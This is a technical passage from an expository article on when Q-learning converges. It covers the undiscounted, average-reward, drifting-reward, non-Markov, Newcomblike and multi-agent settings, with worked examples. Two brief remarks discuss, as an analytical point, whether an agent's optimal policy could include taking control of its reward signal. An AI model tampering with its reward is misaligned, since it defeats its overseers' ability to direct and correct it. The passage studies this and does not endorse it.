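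As an alternative, they propose an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor and hands over control more often when it expects to learn more from doing so. In the limit, it performs at least as well as the mentor, and the probability that it hands over control tends to 0. Plaut and colleagues prove a similar guarantee for MDPs with infinitely many states and no restarts. Their agent asks for help when its situation is unlike anything it has seen, and it assumes that what it has learned carries over to similar states. Its average loss per step relative to the mentor tends to 0, and so does the rate at which it asks for help. Neither guarantee ensures an optimal policy, because if the mentor never takes the door, an agent that works in room A forever satisfies both.

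A designer can instead forbid dangerous actions. Q-learning then finds the best policy among the permitted actions, provided the agent can still try all of them infinitely often. The program must leave the forbidden actions out of the maximum in its updates. Suppose the door is forbidden and its entry starts at 30. The agent never corrects this number, and if the maximum includes it, the entry for work converges to 1 + 0.9 × 30 = 28 instead of 10.

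Forbidding the door lowers the best achievable value in room A from 18 to 10, and the agent can't detect this loss from its experience, which contains no samples of the door. The same gap arises without a ban if the agent never tries an action, which is one reason some researchers doubt that real agents would learn to tamper with their rewards.

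## Do the proofs survive without a discount factor?

A discount factor below 1 keeps values finite and makes the Bellman operator a contraction, so Q* is the only table that solves the Bellman equation.

At γ = 1, an agent in the two-room example collects an infinite total reward whether it works in room A forever or takes the door. Total reward therefore no longer ranks the two policies, even though one earns twice as much reward per step. The contraction argument now shows only that a sweep never moves two tables further apart, and the distance between them may stay the same.

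### Two small failures

Suppose an agent is in a state with two actions. Staying pays 0 and changes nothing, while leaving pays −1 and ends the process. The best policy is to stay forever, so the true value is 0. The Bellman equation at γ = 1 is

V = max { 0 + V, −1 }

and every number from −1 upward solves it. Value iteration that starts at 5 stays at 5, and if it starts at −3 it jumps to −1 and stays there. More experience doesn't help Q-learning. If the entry for staying starts at 5, every sample for it is also 5.

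Policy iteration can stop at the wrong policy. Suppose it starts with the policy of leaving, which has value −1. Staying for one step and then leaving also gives −1, so the improvement step finds no better action and the algorithm stops. With γ = 0.9, staying for one step and then leaving would give −0.9, so the algorithm would switch to staying. The Bellman equation would also have only one solution, 0.

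The other failure involves no choices at all. State X pays 1 and leads to state Y, which pays 0 and leads back to X. Value iteration from zeros gives:

| Sweep | V(X) | V(Y) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The values grow without limit, and their difference alternates between 1 and 0 forever because each sweep turns a difference D into 1 − D. The growth would be harmless if the difference converged, since choosing actions only requires knowing how much better one state is than another. Moving each entry only halfway toward its new value would turn D into D/2 + (1 − D)/2 = 1/2, ending the oscillation after one sweep. Several of the methods below use this trick.

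### Tasks that are certain to end

Some tasks end on their own, and the agent receives nothing after that. Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis studied them in 1991 as stochastic shortest path problems, in which an agent tries to reach an end state at the lowest expected cost. They call a policy proper if it reaches the end state with probability 1 from every starting state, and improper otherwise.

Watkins and Dayan's theorem holds at γ = 1 if every policy is proper. In their card-game proof, discounting makes the rewards after the first m actions negligible, and certain termination has the same effect. Suppose there are n states, and from each one the process ends within n steps with probability at least p > 0, whatever the agent does. Then the probability that it is still running after kn steps is at most (1 − p)^k, which shrinks geometrically in k, just as powers of a discount factor do.

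Tsitsiklis needs a contraction instead, and gets one by giving each state's error its own weight. Chang and Bansal (2026), in *Q-Learning for Reachability in MEC-Free MDPs*, spell out weights that work. Let T(s) be the expected number of steps until the end, starting from s, if the agent delays the end as long as it can. Each step uses up one unit of this time, so for every action a

Σ P(s′ | s, a) T(s′) ≤ T(s) − 1

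Suppose the error in every state s is at most d × T(s). The rewards cancel as before, and after a Bellman update the error in s is at most

d × Σ P(s′ | s, a) T(s′) ≤ d × (T(s) − 1) = d × T(s) × (1 − 1/T(s))

If the longest expected time to the end is 10 steps, each sweep multiplies the weighted error by at most 0.9, as a discount factor of 0.9 would. The two match because a process that ends with probability 0.1 at every step lasts 10 steps on average, and the probability that it is still running and can produce a reward is multiplied by 0.9 at each step.

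Requiring every policy to be proper excludes many ordinary problems. A driver looking for the shortest route could circle the same block forever. Tsitsiklis therefore replaced the requirement with two weaker ones:

- At least one policy is proper.
- Every improper policy has an expected total reward of minus infinity from at least one starting state.

On a road map, the second condition means that every loop has a positive expected length. The stay-or-leave example violates it, because staying forever gives a total reward of zero. If staying gave a reward of −0.01 per step, the equation would become V = max { V − 0.01, −1 }, whose only solution is V = −1.

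Under these conditions, there may be no norm in which the Bellman operator is a contraction, but it is still monotone and has a single fixed point, Q*. The proof bounds the learning table between two others, which start at Q* + c and Q* − c in every entry, for some large c. Repeatedly moving both outer tables halfway toward their Bellman updates makes them converge to Q*. After each move, the learning table eventually falls between the new pair, once old errors and noise have faded.

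The argument works only if the entries of the learning table stay bounded, because some c must be large enough to enclose the table from the start. Tsitsiklis could prove that they stay bounded when no reward is positive and no entry starts above 0. Otherwise, the program had to push the table back whenever it left a preset range. He left open whether the two conditions were enough to keep the entries bounded without these restrictions or corrections. In 2013, Yu and Bertsekas proved that they are, which completed the convergence proof for these problems.

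The program must also fix the entries for the end state at 0. Q-learning never corrects them, and an error in them would carry over to the other states without being reduced by a discount factor.

### Reaching a target

Chang and Bansal use undiscounted Q-learning to maximize the probability of reaching a target. They fix the value of target states at 1 and of all other end states at 0, and give no other reward. They prove that the table of Q-values converges almost surely if every policy eventually reaches an end state.

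They present this as a problem outside shortest-path theory because there may be no policy that is certain to reach the target, which seems to overstate the difference. If we merge all end states into one and pay a reward of 1 for arriving through the target, every policy is proper, and Tsitsiklis's 1994 theorem already gives convergence. The explicit weights and the experiments are more informative. The plain algorithm provably converges, but on a benchmark whose target was 76 steps away, it still had the largest possible error after 280 million samples, even though every episode had reached the target. A version that replays each episode's updates in reverse order also provably converges, and it needed 215 samples because the target's value travels all the way back in one pass.

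The assumption that no policy can postpone termination forever also ensures that a greedy policy terminates. Suppose this assumption fails because an agent can either wait, which changes nothing, or go, which reaches the target for certain. Without discounting, both actions have a value of 1, since an agent that waits can still go later. A greedy policy that breaks the tie in favor of waiting never reaches the target, even though its action values are exactly correct.

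### Average reward per step

For tasks that never end, such as managing a queue, researchers usually replace the total with the gain, the long-run average reward per step. In the two-room example, working in A forever has a gain of 1 and taking the door has a gain of 2. The relative value h(s) measures how much more or less an agent collects in total because it starts in s, after subtracting the gain g at every step. For an optimal policy with the same gain from every state,

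g + h(s) = maxₐ { r(s,a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) h(s′) }

If we set h(B) to 0, the equation gives g = 2 and h(A) = −2. An agent that starts in A earns 2 units less in total than one that starts in B, because it earns nothing on the step through the door. Adding the same constant to both relative values gives another solution, but this doesn't change which action is best.

Relative value iteration solves this equation when the model is known. Wan, Yu and Sutton (2024), in *On Convergence of Average-Reward Q-Learning in Weakly Communicating Markov Decision Processes*, describe a version for Q-values based on work by Schweitzer from 1971:

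new Q(s,a) = Q(s,a) + α { r(s,a) − f(Q) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) max_b Q(s′,b) − Q(s,a) }

Here f(Q) is how much an ordinary Bellman update would change one fixed reference entry. Subtracting it stops the table from drifting upward, and a step size α strictly between 0 and 1 prevents oscillation. In the two-state cycle, with X as the reference and α = 1/2, the first sweep from zeros gives 0 for X and −0.5 for Y. These relative values are already correct, and on the second sweep f(Q) equals the gain, 0.5. The method converges whenever the optimal gain is the same from every state, so a planner can use it on the two rooms.

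In 2001, Abounadi, Bertsekas and Borkar turned the method into a learning algorithm, RVI Q-learning. It replaces the averages with samples:

new Q(s,a) = Q(s,a) + α { r − f(Q) + max_b Q(s′,b) − Q(s,a) }

f(Q) can be the current value of one reference entry, or the mean or maximum of the table. It works as an estimate of the gain because the updates correct it. If f(Q) is below the gain, the updates subtract too little, so the whole table drifts upward and f(Q) rises with it. The reverse happens if f(Q) is too high, and the table settles where f(Q) equals the gain.

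Their proof covers unichain MDPs, in which every policy eventually confines the agent to a single group of states that it keeps revisiting. Wan and colleagues extended it to weakly communicating MDPs, in which some policy leads from each state to any other, excluding states that the agent leaves for good under every policy. The two-room example belongs to neither class, since an agent can stay in A forever but can't return from B.

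In a weakly communicating MDP, two solutions of the optimality equation may differ by more than a constant. Suppose an agent gets a reward of 1 for working in either of two rooms and 0 for moving between them. An optimal agent never has to move, so any relative values that differ by at most 1 between the rooms solve the equation. RVI Q-learning then converges to a set of solutions instead of a single table, and every solution in the set yields an optimal policy.

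Choosing the reference entry is awkward, because it should belong to a pair that the agent visits often. In a maze, those pairs lie on the best path, which the agent has yet to find. Wan, Naik and Sutton (2020), in *Learning and Planning in Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes*, avoid the choice with Differential Q-learning, which keeps a separate estimate ḡ of the gain:

δ = r − ḡ + max_b Q(s′,b) − Q(s,a)

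new Q(s,a) = Q(s,a) + αδ and new ḡ = ḡ + ηαδ

where η is a positive constant. The estimate always moves by η times the change in the table, so ḡ equals η times the sum of all entries, plus a constant. Differential Q-learning is therefore RVI Q-learning with a particular f, and a slight extension of the older proof covers it. The 2020 theorem assumes that the MDP is communicating and that its relative values are unique up to a constant.

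In an experiment where an agent accepted or rejected customers for ten servers, Differential Q-learning learned well over a wide range of settings. RVI Q-learning performed equally well with a good reference state-action pair, but badly with pairs that rarely occurred, such as those with all ten servers free.

Both algorithms require the agent to update every state-action pair at least some fixed fraction of the time in the long run, which is a stronger condition than visiting every pair infinitely often. GLIE exploration is enough in the discounted case but doesn't meet this condition, because the share of steps on which the agent tries an inferior action tends to 0. These average-reward theorems therefore cover only agents that keep exploring at a steady rate, and so keep losing some reward.

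### Why each pair needs its own step size

Average-reward learning also requires stricter conditions on step sizes. In discounted Q-learning, the step size can be 1/k at the kth step of the run, whichever pair the agent has just tried. *From Set Convergence to Pointwise Convergence* proves that without discounting, such shared step sizes lead to the wrong table unless the agent tries all pairs equally often.

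For example, suppose one state has two actions. Action x gives a reward of 1, and the agent tries it 20 percent of the time. Action y gives 0.5, and the agent tries it 80 percent of the time. In the correct table, x's entry is 0.5 higher than y's. At γ = 1, each use of the action with the highest entry raises that entry by α times its reward. The average rise per step is therefore 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 times α when x is highest, and 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 times α when y is highest. So y overtakes x, and the gap settles with y ahead by 1. The greedy policy then gets half the reward it could, however long the agent learns.

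More generally, shared step sizes make the table settle where

(how often the agent tries the pair) × (average change per try) = the same number for all pairs

At the correct table, the average change per try equals the gain for every pair, so trying some pairs more often than others distorts the table. Under discounting, that average change is 0, so unequal frequencies do no damage. Dividing each pair's step size by its frequency corrects the distortion. A step size of α/(N + h) does this automatically, where N is the pair's visit count and α and h are constants. The steps for action x are then about four times as large as those for y.

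With these step sizes, the paper analyzes ordinary Q-learning at γ = 1 without subtracting a gain. The entries may all diverge, but their differences converge. If α is large enough, the mean squared error in the differences falls like 1/k after k steps, up to logarithmic factors, so halving the root-mean-square error takes about four times as many steps. If α is too small, convergence can be arbitrarily slow. Shifting the table after each update, so that its highest and lowest entries are equally far from 0, makes the entries themselves converge at the same rate.

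The proof assumes that every Bellman update shrinks the spread between the highest and lowest errors by a fixed factor. This is true if any two state-action pairs share a possible next state, but false in the two-state cycle. *Achieving $\varepsilon^{-2}$ Dependence for Average-Reward Q-Learning with a New Contraction Principle* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) assumes instead that the agent can reach one particular state from everywhere under every deterministic policy. Its algorithm learns as if the agent stayed put half of the time, which removes oscillations much as half-steps do, and it achieves the same dependence on accuracy. *Non-asymptotic Convergence of Average-reward Q-learning with Options* (Saha, Deb and colleagues, 2026) extends such rates to agents that choose among multi-step actions.

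### How γ changes the best policy

Keeping γ slightly below 1 avoids all these complications. The classical theorem then applies, but it guarantees the best policy for that γ, which may differ from the policy that is best in the long run. In the two-room example, taking the door is better only if γ exceeds 0.5.

This threshold depends on the environment. Suppose the door opens onto a passage, so that the agent needs n steps without reward to get from A to B. Leaving is then worth 2γⁿ/(1 − γ), compared with 1/(1 − γ) for staying, so the agent should leave only if γⁿ exceeds 1/2:

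| Steps from A to B | Leaving is better if γ exceeds |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.933 |
| 100 | 0.9931 |

At γ = 0.9 and ten steps, leaving A is worth about 7 and staying is worth 10. Q-learning therefore correctly converges to a table whose greedy policy stays in A forever, even though that policy earns half the achievable gain. The same arithmetic applies to any plan that gives up reward now for more later, including a plan to take control of the reward signal, so whether an optimal policy includes such a plan depends partly on γ.

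A policy is Blackwell optimal if it is optimal for every γ between some threshold and 1. David Blackwell showed in 1962 that every finite MDP has such a policy. For each passage in the table, that policy is to leave. A Blackwell-optimal policy always has the highest possible gain, but a policy with the highest gain may not be Blackwell optimal, because rewards over a finite number of steps don't affect gain. If room A had both a direct door and a 100-step passage to B, a policy that took the passage would still have a gain of 2, but only taking the direct door would be Blackwell optimal.

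A user who doesn't know the environment doesn't know the threshold either, and choosing γ very close to 1 to be safe takes far more samples. Q-learning's sample requirement grows with the fourth power of 1/(1 − γ), so going from γ = 0.9 to 0.9931 multiplies it by about 44,000. *Feasible $Q$-Learning for Average Reward Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Gummadi and colleagues, 2024) instead raises γ toward 1 during learning, so the user needn't choose a final value. But the values the table is meant to learn then keep changing while the contraction gets weaker. As a result, the guarantee for the gain of the learned policy is poor, and halving the permitted loss takes 256 times as many samples.

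## What happens when rewards drift, depend on history or react to the agent?

Tsitsiklis's proof requires Q* to stay the same in every round. If rewards change during learning, the estimates can end a round close to values that are already out of date. Rewards may change because the environment changes, because other agents are learning, or because the agent alters its own reward signal.

### Rewards that settle down or stay close to fixed values

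Suppose that every reward always stays within δ of some fixed base reward. A Bellman update with the current rewards then differs from one with the base rewards by at most δ. If every entry is within D of the base Q*, the average target for the next updates is within γD + δ of it, where Tsitsiklis's proof had γD. The rounds therefore keep shrinking the error until D = γD + δ, so Q-learning ends up within

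δ/(1 − γ)

of the base Q*. For δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, that is 0.1.

If the rewards converge, we can make δ as small as we like by applying the argument from a late enough step, so the table still converges to the Q* of the limiting rewards. *Choice-Model-Assisted Q-learning for Delayed-Feedback Revenue Management* (2026) includes a theorem of this kind for finite MDPs in which every policy keeps returning to all states.

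*Value Function Based Reinforcement Learning in Changing Markovian Environments* (Csáji and Monostori, 2008) proves a more general result. Both rewards and transition probabilities can vary forever, as long as they stay close to those of a base MDP with only finitely many exceptions. If only the rewards vary, Q-learning ends up within 4δ/(1 − γ)² of the base MDP's Q*. In the example, this bound is 4.0, which is 40 times the bound above.

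Their bound is looser because the theorem covers any sequence of contractions and uses only the distance between their fixed points. Csáji and Monostori give an example that alternates between two functions with fixed points 1 and −1. Each function multiplies the distance between any two inputs by 0.9, but can move an input past its fixed point. Starting from 0, the results get further from 0 until they alternate between about 19 and −19. A change in rewards can't cause this, because it shifts the result of a Bellman update by at most δ, whatever the table contains.

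The bound is even weaker for transition probabilities. If the probabilities for each state-action pair differ from the base by a total of 0.01, and rewards can be as high as 2, the theorem guarantees only that the table ends up within 72 of Q*. This guarantee is uninformative because no value can exceed 20 in that case.

Bounded rewards that never settle can keep the Q-table from converging. Suppose an action ends the process and pays 0 on the first try, 2 on the next two, 0 on the next four, 2 on the next eight and so on. With a step size of 1/n on the nth try, the action's Q-value keeps swinging between about 2/3 and 4/3.

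### Tracking a reward that keeps moving

A reward that rises steadily eventually leaves any fixed range, so we must measure the error against the current optimal values. For value iteration, we assume that no reward changes by more than δ from one sweep to the next.

Let m be the largest change in any optimal value between two sweeps. The old and new optimal values are fixed points of the old and new Bellman operators. Replacing the old values with the new ones changes the result of a Bellman update by at most γm, and replacing the old rewards with the new ones changes it by at most δ. So m ≤ γm + δ, which gives

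m ≤ δ/(1 − γ)

A sweep shrinks the largest error e to at most γe, after which the optimal values move by at most m. Therefore

new e ≤ γe + δ/(1 − γ)

and the error in the long run is at most δ/(1 − γ)². *A Contractive Feedback Semantics for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves the same recursion for changing contractions in general. For δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, the optimal values move by at most 0.1 per sweep and the error is at most 1.0. At γ = 0.99, the error can reach 100.

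The error reaches this bound if the reward in room B rises by 0.01 per sweep. The true value of B then rises by 0.1 per sweep, and the table ends up 1.0 behind, or ten sweeps of change. If the reward started below 1, the agent should start taking the door when the reward passes about 1.11, but the greedy policy switches ten sweeps late.

Q-learning falls further behind because it moves each entry only part of the way. If the agent updates room B with a constant step size α while the reward rises by δ per update, the entry lags by

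δ/(α(1 − γ)²)

For α = 0.1, that is 10. The lag grows without limit as α approaches 0, so step sizes that meet the Robbins-Monro conditions prevent the estimates from tracking an environment that keeps changing.

A larger step size reduces the lag but lets in more noise. Suppose an action ends the process, its average reward rises by 0.01 per try, and each reward is 1 above or below the average with equal probability:

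| Step size | Lag | Standard deviation from noise | Typical total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.07 | 1.00 |
| 0.06 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.24 |
| 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.58 | 0.58 |

*Stochastic Tracking of Drifting Affine Fixed Points* (Khodadadian, 2026) derives a formula for the step size that balances the two, which gives about 0.06 here. The step size grows with the cube root of the target's average squared change, so a target that moves twice as fast needs a step size about 1.6 times as large. For a single entry with normally distributed noise, and over a certain range of drift, no method can do better than this step size by more than a constant factor, even if it sees future observations. The analysis covers learning the values of a fixed policy, but not Q-learning, whose maximum over actions makes the update nonlinear.

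Shrinking steps can still work if the changes in the environment shrink faster than the steps do. If the target moves by t^(−p) at time t and the step size is t^(−ω), the estimate lags behind the target by roughly t^(ω−p), which tends to 0 when p is greater than ω. *An Adiabatic Theorem for Policy Tracking with TD-learning* (2020) gives a condition of this type for learning the values of a policy while the transition probabilities change.

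Another approach is to forget everything from time to time. Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Model-Free Non-Stationary RL*, divide learning into epochs and reset every entry to its highest possible value at the start of each one, so that the agent tries everything again. They also add a bonus to each entry to allow for changes within the epoch. They compare the agent with the best policy for each episode. Over T steps, its total loss is at most of order

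Δ^(1/3) T^(2/3)

where Δ is the total change in rewards and transition probabilities, and the sizes of the MDP and the episodes are fixed. If Δ is fixed as well, eight times as many steps halve the average loss per step. If the environment keeps changing at a constant rate, Δ grows in proportion to T and so does the bound, so the average loss need not disappear. Mao and colleagues also proved a lower bound for every algorithm that matches theirs except for the cube root of the episode length.

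A full reset discards knowledge that may still be correct. *Efficient Restarts in Non-Stationary Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Nonaka, Ambrozak and colleagues, 2025) instead proposes raising each entry only by the most that its optimal value can have changed. It also proposes triggering resets when recent rewards suggest that relearning would help. Compared with scheduled full resets, these methods reduced the loss by up to 74 percent in one simulated environment and up to 91 percent in another. These gains are experimental, and both the size of a partial reset and the original schedule depend on knowing how much the environment can change.

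### Changing rewards without changing the best policy

Designers sometimes add rewards to guide an agent toward promising states. Ng, Harada and Russell showed in 1999 how to do this without affecting which policies are optimal. In their method, potential-based shaping, the designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and adds

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for every move from s to s′. Along any path, each potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, except the first:

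(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + … = −Φ(s₀)

If γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, the agent's total discounted reward from s₀ changes by the same amount whatever it does, so all the Q-values in a state shift equally and keep their order.

For example, suppose room B has a potential of 10 and room A a potential of 0. The reward for going through the door becomes 0.9 × 10 = 9, and the reward for work in B becomes 2 + 9 − 10 = 1. Room B is then worth 10, so the door is still worth 9 + 0.9 × 10 = 18. Work in A is still worth 17.2, so the door remains the better choice. An agent that starts with a table of zeros now gets a sample of 9 on its first trip through the door instead of 0. An ordinary bonus can change the best policy. Adding 1 to the reward for each step of work in A would make working there forever worth 20, more than the door's 18, and the agent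 would never leave.

Devlin and Kudenko extended the result in 2012 to potentials that change over time. The added reward becomes γΦ(s′, t + 1) − Φ(s, t), and the terms cancel in the same way, so the rewards can keep changing forever without changing the optimal policies.

A learning agent's table can still be wrong for a while after a potential changes. Suppose the potential of A is 0 while the agent learns that work there is worth 17.2. The potential then rises permanently to 5, and the agent relearns the door first, lowering its entry from 18 to 13. The greedy policy now wrongly chooses work, and continues to do so until the agent has also relearned that entry, whose correct value is now 12.2. If the potentials settle, Q-learning converges as it does with any rewards that settle. If they never do, the optimal policy still stays the same because the potentials cancel, but the table isn't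 guaranteed to become correct.

### Rewards that depend on an earlier event

Suppose room B gives a reward of 2 per step if the agent worked in room A at least once before taking the door, and 0 otherwise. Someone returns the agent to A after a fixed number of steps in B, which erases the effect of earlier work. The best policy is to work once and then take the door, which has a value of 1 + 0.9 × 18 = 17.2.

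The rule never changes, but the reward in B depends on something that the state doesn't record. The table has one entry for work in B, which has to cover a situation worth 20 and another worth 0. Q-learning averages them according to how often each occurs, so the result depends on the behavior policy:

| Chance of taking the door at each choice | Entry for B | Entry for the door | Entry for work in A | Greedy policy | Its true value |
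|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 10 | 9 | 10 | Work forever | 10 |
| 1/5 | 16 | 14.4 | 13.96 | Take the door at once | 0 |

In both cases the table converges, but the greedy policy is far from optimal. A deterministic policy that depends only on the current room is worth at most 10, while a random one that takes the door with probability 1/8 at each choice is worth about 12.5. By contrast, an MDP always has an optimal deterministic policy.

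If the agent uses its table to choose actions, the average changes as it learns. While the agent mostly chooses to work, nearly all of its trips to B come after working, so the entry for B rises until taking the door looks better than working. The agent then takes the door without working first and receives no reward in B, so the entry falls again.

Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan proved in 1994 that Q-learning converges when an agent treats incomplete observations as states, provided that it follows a fixed policy that keeps trying every action. The limit solves a Bellman equation whose rewards and transition probabilities are averages over the hidden states, weighted by how often each occurs under the behavior policy. *Q-Learning for Stochastic Control under General Information Structures and Non-Markovian Environments* (2023) proves convergence for a broader class of non-Markovian processes,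 provided that their long-run averages converge. Neither result guarantees that the greedy policy for the limiting Q-values performs well.

The averaging does no harm if the situations that share an entry have the same Q-values. Suppose the discount factor is 0.9, and one history leads to a reward of 2 and a next state worth 20, while another leads to a reward of 3.8 and a next state worth 18. Both give a sample of 20, so the agent loses nothing by treating them as the same. Majeed and Hutter proved in 2018 that Q-learning can converge to the optimal values under this condition, even if the process has infinitely many underlying states. *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning* (2021) confirms this in simulations, including one in which an infinite process appears to the agent as only three states.

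### Adding memory to the state

The usual repair is to store the missing information in the state. In the example, one yes-or-no record of whether the agent has worked is enough. It splits each room into two states and expands the table from three entries to six. Before any work, the door is worth 0 and work is worth 17.2. After work, the door is worth 18. The process is Markov again, so the classical theorem applies, but the agent has to try every action in each new state infinitely often.

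A reward machine is an automaton that generalizes this idea. It changes state when certain events occur, and its state determines the reward. Adding the machine's state to the environment's state makes the reward Markov. A machine with u states multiplies the size of the table by u, and tracking k independent yes-or-no events takes 2^k states. The designer also has to know which events matter.

If rewards follow a fixed schedule that restarts with each episode, the state is missing the current time step. *Non-stationary and Varying-discounting Markov Decision Processes for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that a generalized form of Q-learning converges in this case, by treating each combination of time and state as a separate state. An episode of 100 steps then needs a table about 100 times as large.

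When nobody knows what to record, the agent can use its most recent observations and actions as the state. With 10 possible observations and 4 actions, a table for the current observation alone has 40 entries. Adding the last three actions and observations increases that to 2.56 million. This finite-memory Q-learning converges, and its limit is close to optimal if old observations gradually lose their influence on what the agent can infer about the hidden state. That condition fails in the two-room example, because the agent's earlier work still determines the reward after a few steps in B have pushed it out of memory.

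An exact method replaces the hidden state with a belief, which is the probability of each hidden state given everything observed so far. *A Contractive Feedback Semantics for Reinforcement Learning* explains that beliefs form a Markov process, and that the best policy based on them does as well as the best policy based on the full history. But these probabilities can take any value between 0 and 1, so no finite table can list every belief, and calculating beliefs requires a model of the environment.

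### Rewards that depend on the agent's policy

Adding memory doesn't help when the reward depends on what the agent is disposed to do as well as what it has done. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of self-driving cars. A careful car may do well in a trial, but other drivers cut in front of such cars more often once they know that the cars always give way. The result of a careful action then depends on the car's whole policy.

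One of their examples is a game called Death in Damascus. An agent chooses between staying in Damascus and fleeing to Aleppo. Death knows the agent's policy and picks a city with the same probabilities. The agent gets 0 if they meet and 10 if they don't. If the agent stays in Damascus with probability p, the average rewards are

- Damascus: 10(1 − p)
- Aleppo: 10p

Aleppo is better when p is above 1/2, and Damascus is better when p is below 1/2. The agent has no reason to change its policy only when p = 1/2. Bell and colleagues call such a policy ratifiable, meaning that every action the agent takes under it is among the best available, given that the agent follows it.

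"Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments" proves that a learner can converge only to a ratifiable policy, meaning one whose actions are all optimal given that the agent follows that policy. The proof assumes that the learner becomes greedy in the limit and that its Q-values become accurate whenever its policy converges. If the policy converged to one that takes an inferior action, the Q-value of that action would eventually fall below that of a better one, and the learner would stop choosing it, which is a contradiction. Q-learning's Q-values meet the accuracy condition under the usual assumptions about exploration and step sizes, provided that rewards and transition probabilities depend continuously on the policy.

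In Death in Damascus, an ε-greedy agent can't converge, because it never chooses both cities with equal probability. If it goes to the city with the higher entry with probability 0.9, that city gives an average reward of 1 and the other gives 9. The entries therefore move toward each other and cross, the agent switches cities, and the same thing happens in reverse. Its average reward is 1.8, compared with 5 for choosing at random. If exploration fades out, as under GLIE, the average reward tends to 0, because the policy at any given moment is almost deterministic and Death nearly always finds the agent, even though it may spend half of its time in each city.

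An agent using Boltzmann exploration can converge to a randomized policy. Bell and colleagues tested this in a version of the game where meeting Death in Aleppo gives a reward of 5. The only ratifiable policy is to flee with probability 2/3, and the agents reliably learned it if their exploration faded slowly enough. Every game that depends continuously on the policy has a ratifiable policy, but Boltzmann agents don't always converge to one. Bell and colleagues constructed a three-action game in which the agent moves away from the only ratifiable policy whenever it comes close, and with probability 1 its policy never converges.

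A ratifiable policy can also be a poor one. In the paper's version of Newcomb's problem, an agent takes either one box or two. If it takes one box with probability q, taking one pays 10q on average and taking two pays 10q + 5. Taking two boxes pays more whatever q is, so the only ratifiable policy is to always take two. That policy earns 5, while always taking one box would earn 10. An agent that stopped exploring early might keep taking one box forever, but an agent that tries both actions infinitely often cannot settle on always taking one.

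In an MDP, a policy is optimal if no single change of action can improve it. The proof compares policies under the same rewards, so it fails when changing the policy changes the rewards. A learner could instead estimate the value of each policy as a whole. In Newcomb's problem, it would then find that always taking one box earns more. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) tests an agent designed for such problems, but only in settings with a single state. Larger problems have too many policies to compare one by one, and the best policy may be one that chooses actions at random.

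## Why can agents that learn side by side fail to converge?

In Death in Damascus, the agent's rewards changed because Death knew its policy. Two ordinary Q-learners that share an environment can have a similar problem, because each one's rewards depend on what the other is currently doing.

Researchers model this as a Markov game, an MDP in which the reward and the next state depend on the actions of all agents. Suppose that two agents each run ordinary Q-learning and ignore each other, which makes them independent learners. If ρ is the second agent's current policy, the average target for the first agent's entry Q(s,a) is

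Σ_b ρ(b | s) { r(s,a,b) + γ Σ P(s′ | s,a,b) max_c Q(s′,c) }

where b runs over the second agent's actions. For any fixed ρ, this is the Bellman operator of an MDP and a contraction. If the second agent stopped learning, the first would therefore converge to a best response. While both learn, any update to the second agent's table can change ρ, and with it the first agent's operator and fixed point, so the convergence proof no longer applies. The bounds for drifting rewards help only if ρ changes little, which greedy policies don't ensure.

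### Matching pennies

In matching pennies, two agents each show heads or tails. The matcher gets 1 if the sides are the same and −1 if they differ, and the mismatcher gets the opposite. The game ends after each round, so only the immediate reward matters. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies in which no agent can gain by changing its own policy alone. In the only Nash equilibrium of this game, both agents show each side with probability 1/2, and each gets an average reward of 0.

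Suppose both agents are ε-greedy and show the side with the higher entry with probability 0.9. In each round, let every entry move halfway toward its average reward against the other agent's current policy, which leaves out sampling noise. *Stability of Multi-Agent Learning in Competitive Networks* (2023) uses this averaged form of Q-learning for repeated games. When the mismatcher favors heads, the matcher's average reward is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 for heads and −0.8 for tails.

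| Round | Matcher: heads, tails | Mismatcher: heads, tails | Matcher favors | Mismatcher favors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.16, −0.16 | 0.48, −0.48 | Heads | Heads |
| 2 | 0.48, −0.48 | −0.16, 0.16 | Heads | Tails |
| 3 | −0.16, 0.16 | −0.48, 0.48 | Tails | Tails |
| 4 | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.16, −0.16 | Tails | Heads |
| 5 | 0.16, −0.16 | 0.48, −0.48 | Heads | Heads |

Round 5 repeats round 1, so the cycle never ends. Whichever agent is losing switches sides, which makes the other agent lose.

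A smaller step size shrinks the entries but doesn't stop the agents from switching. At a step size of 0.1, the same four-round cycle exists with entries no larger than 0.084. As the step size tends to 0, so do the entries, and 0 is the correct value of both actions at the equilibrium. But each agent still shows one side 90 percent of the time, and an opponent who knew which side that was could win 0.8 per round.

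Boltzmann exploration can end the cycle because its probabilities change gradually. Near the equilibrium, a gap of d between one agent's entries shifts the target for the other agent's gap by about d/τ, where τ is the temperature. Each round then multiplies small deviations by

√((1 − α)² + (α/τ)²)

This is below 1 when τ exceeds √(α/(2 − α)), which is 0.58 for a step size of 0.5 and 0.23 for a step size of 0.1. Large steps and little exploration both favor cycling.

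Simulations of matching pennies with two states show a similar pattern. In *Deterministic limit of temporal difference reinforcement learning for stochastic games* (2018), Q-learners settled on choosing each action with equal probability, except that they entered a periodic cycle when the step size was high and γ was low. Actor-critic learners appeared chaotic at every setting, meaning that tiny differences at the start grew until the path became unpredictable. *Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games* (2026) found cycles and chaos without exploration, and convergence to a randomized equilibrium with it. Chaos can also occur in games with only one state. *Towards a taxonomy of learning dynamics in 2 x 2 games* (2017) found it in one-state games with two actions per player, and *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games* (2011) found it in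 larger games with random payoffs.

### Averaging over the past

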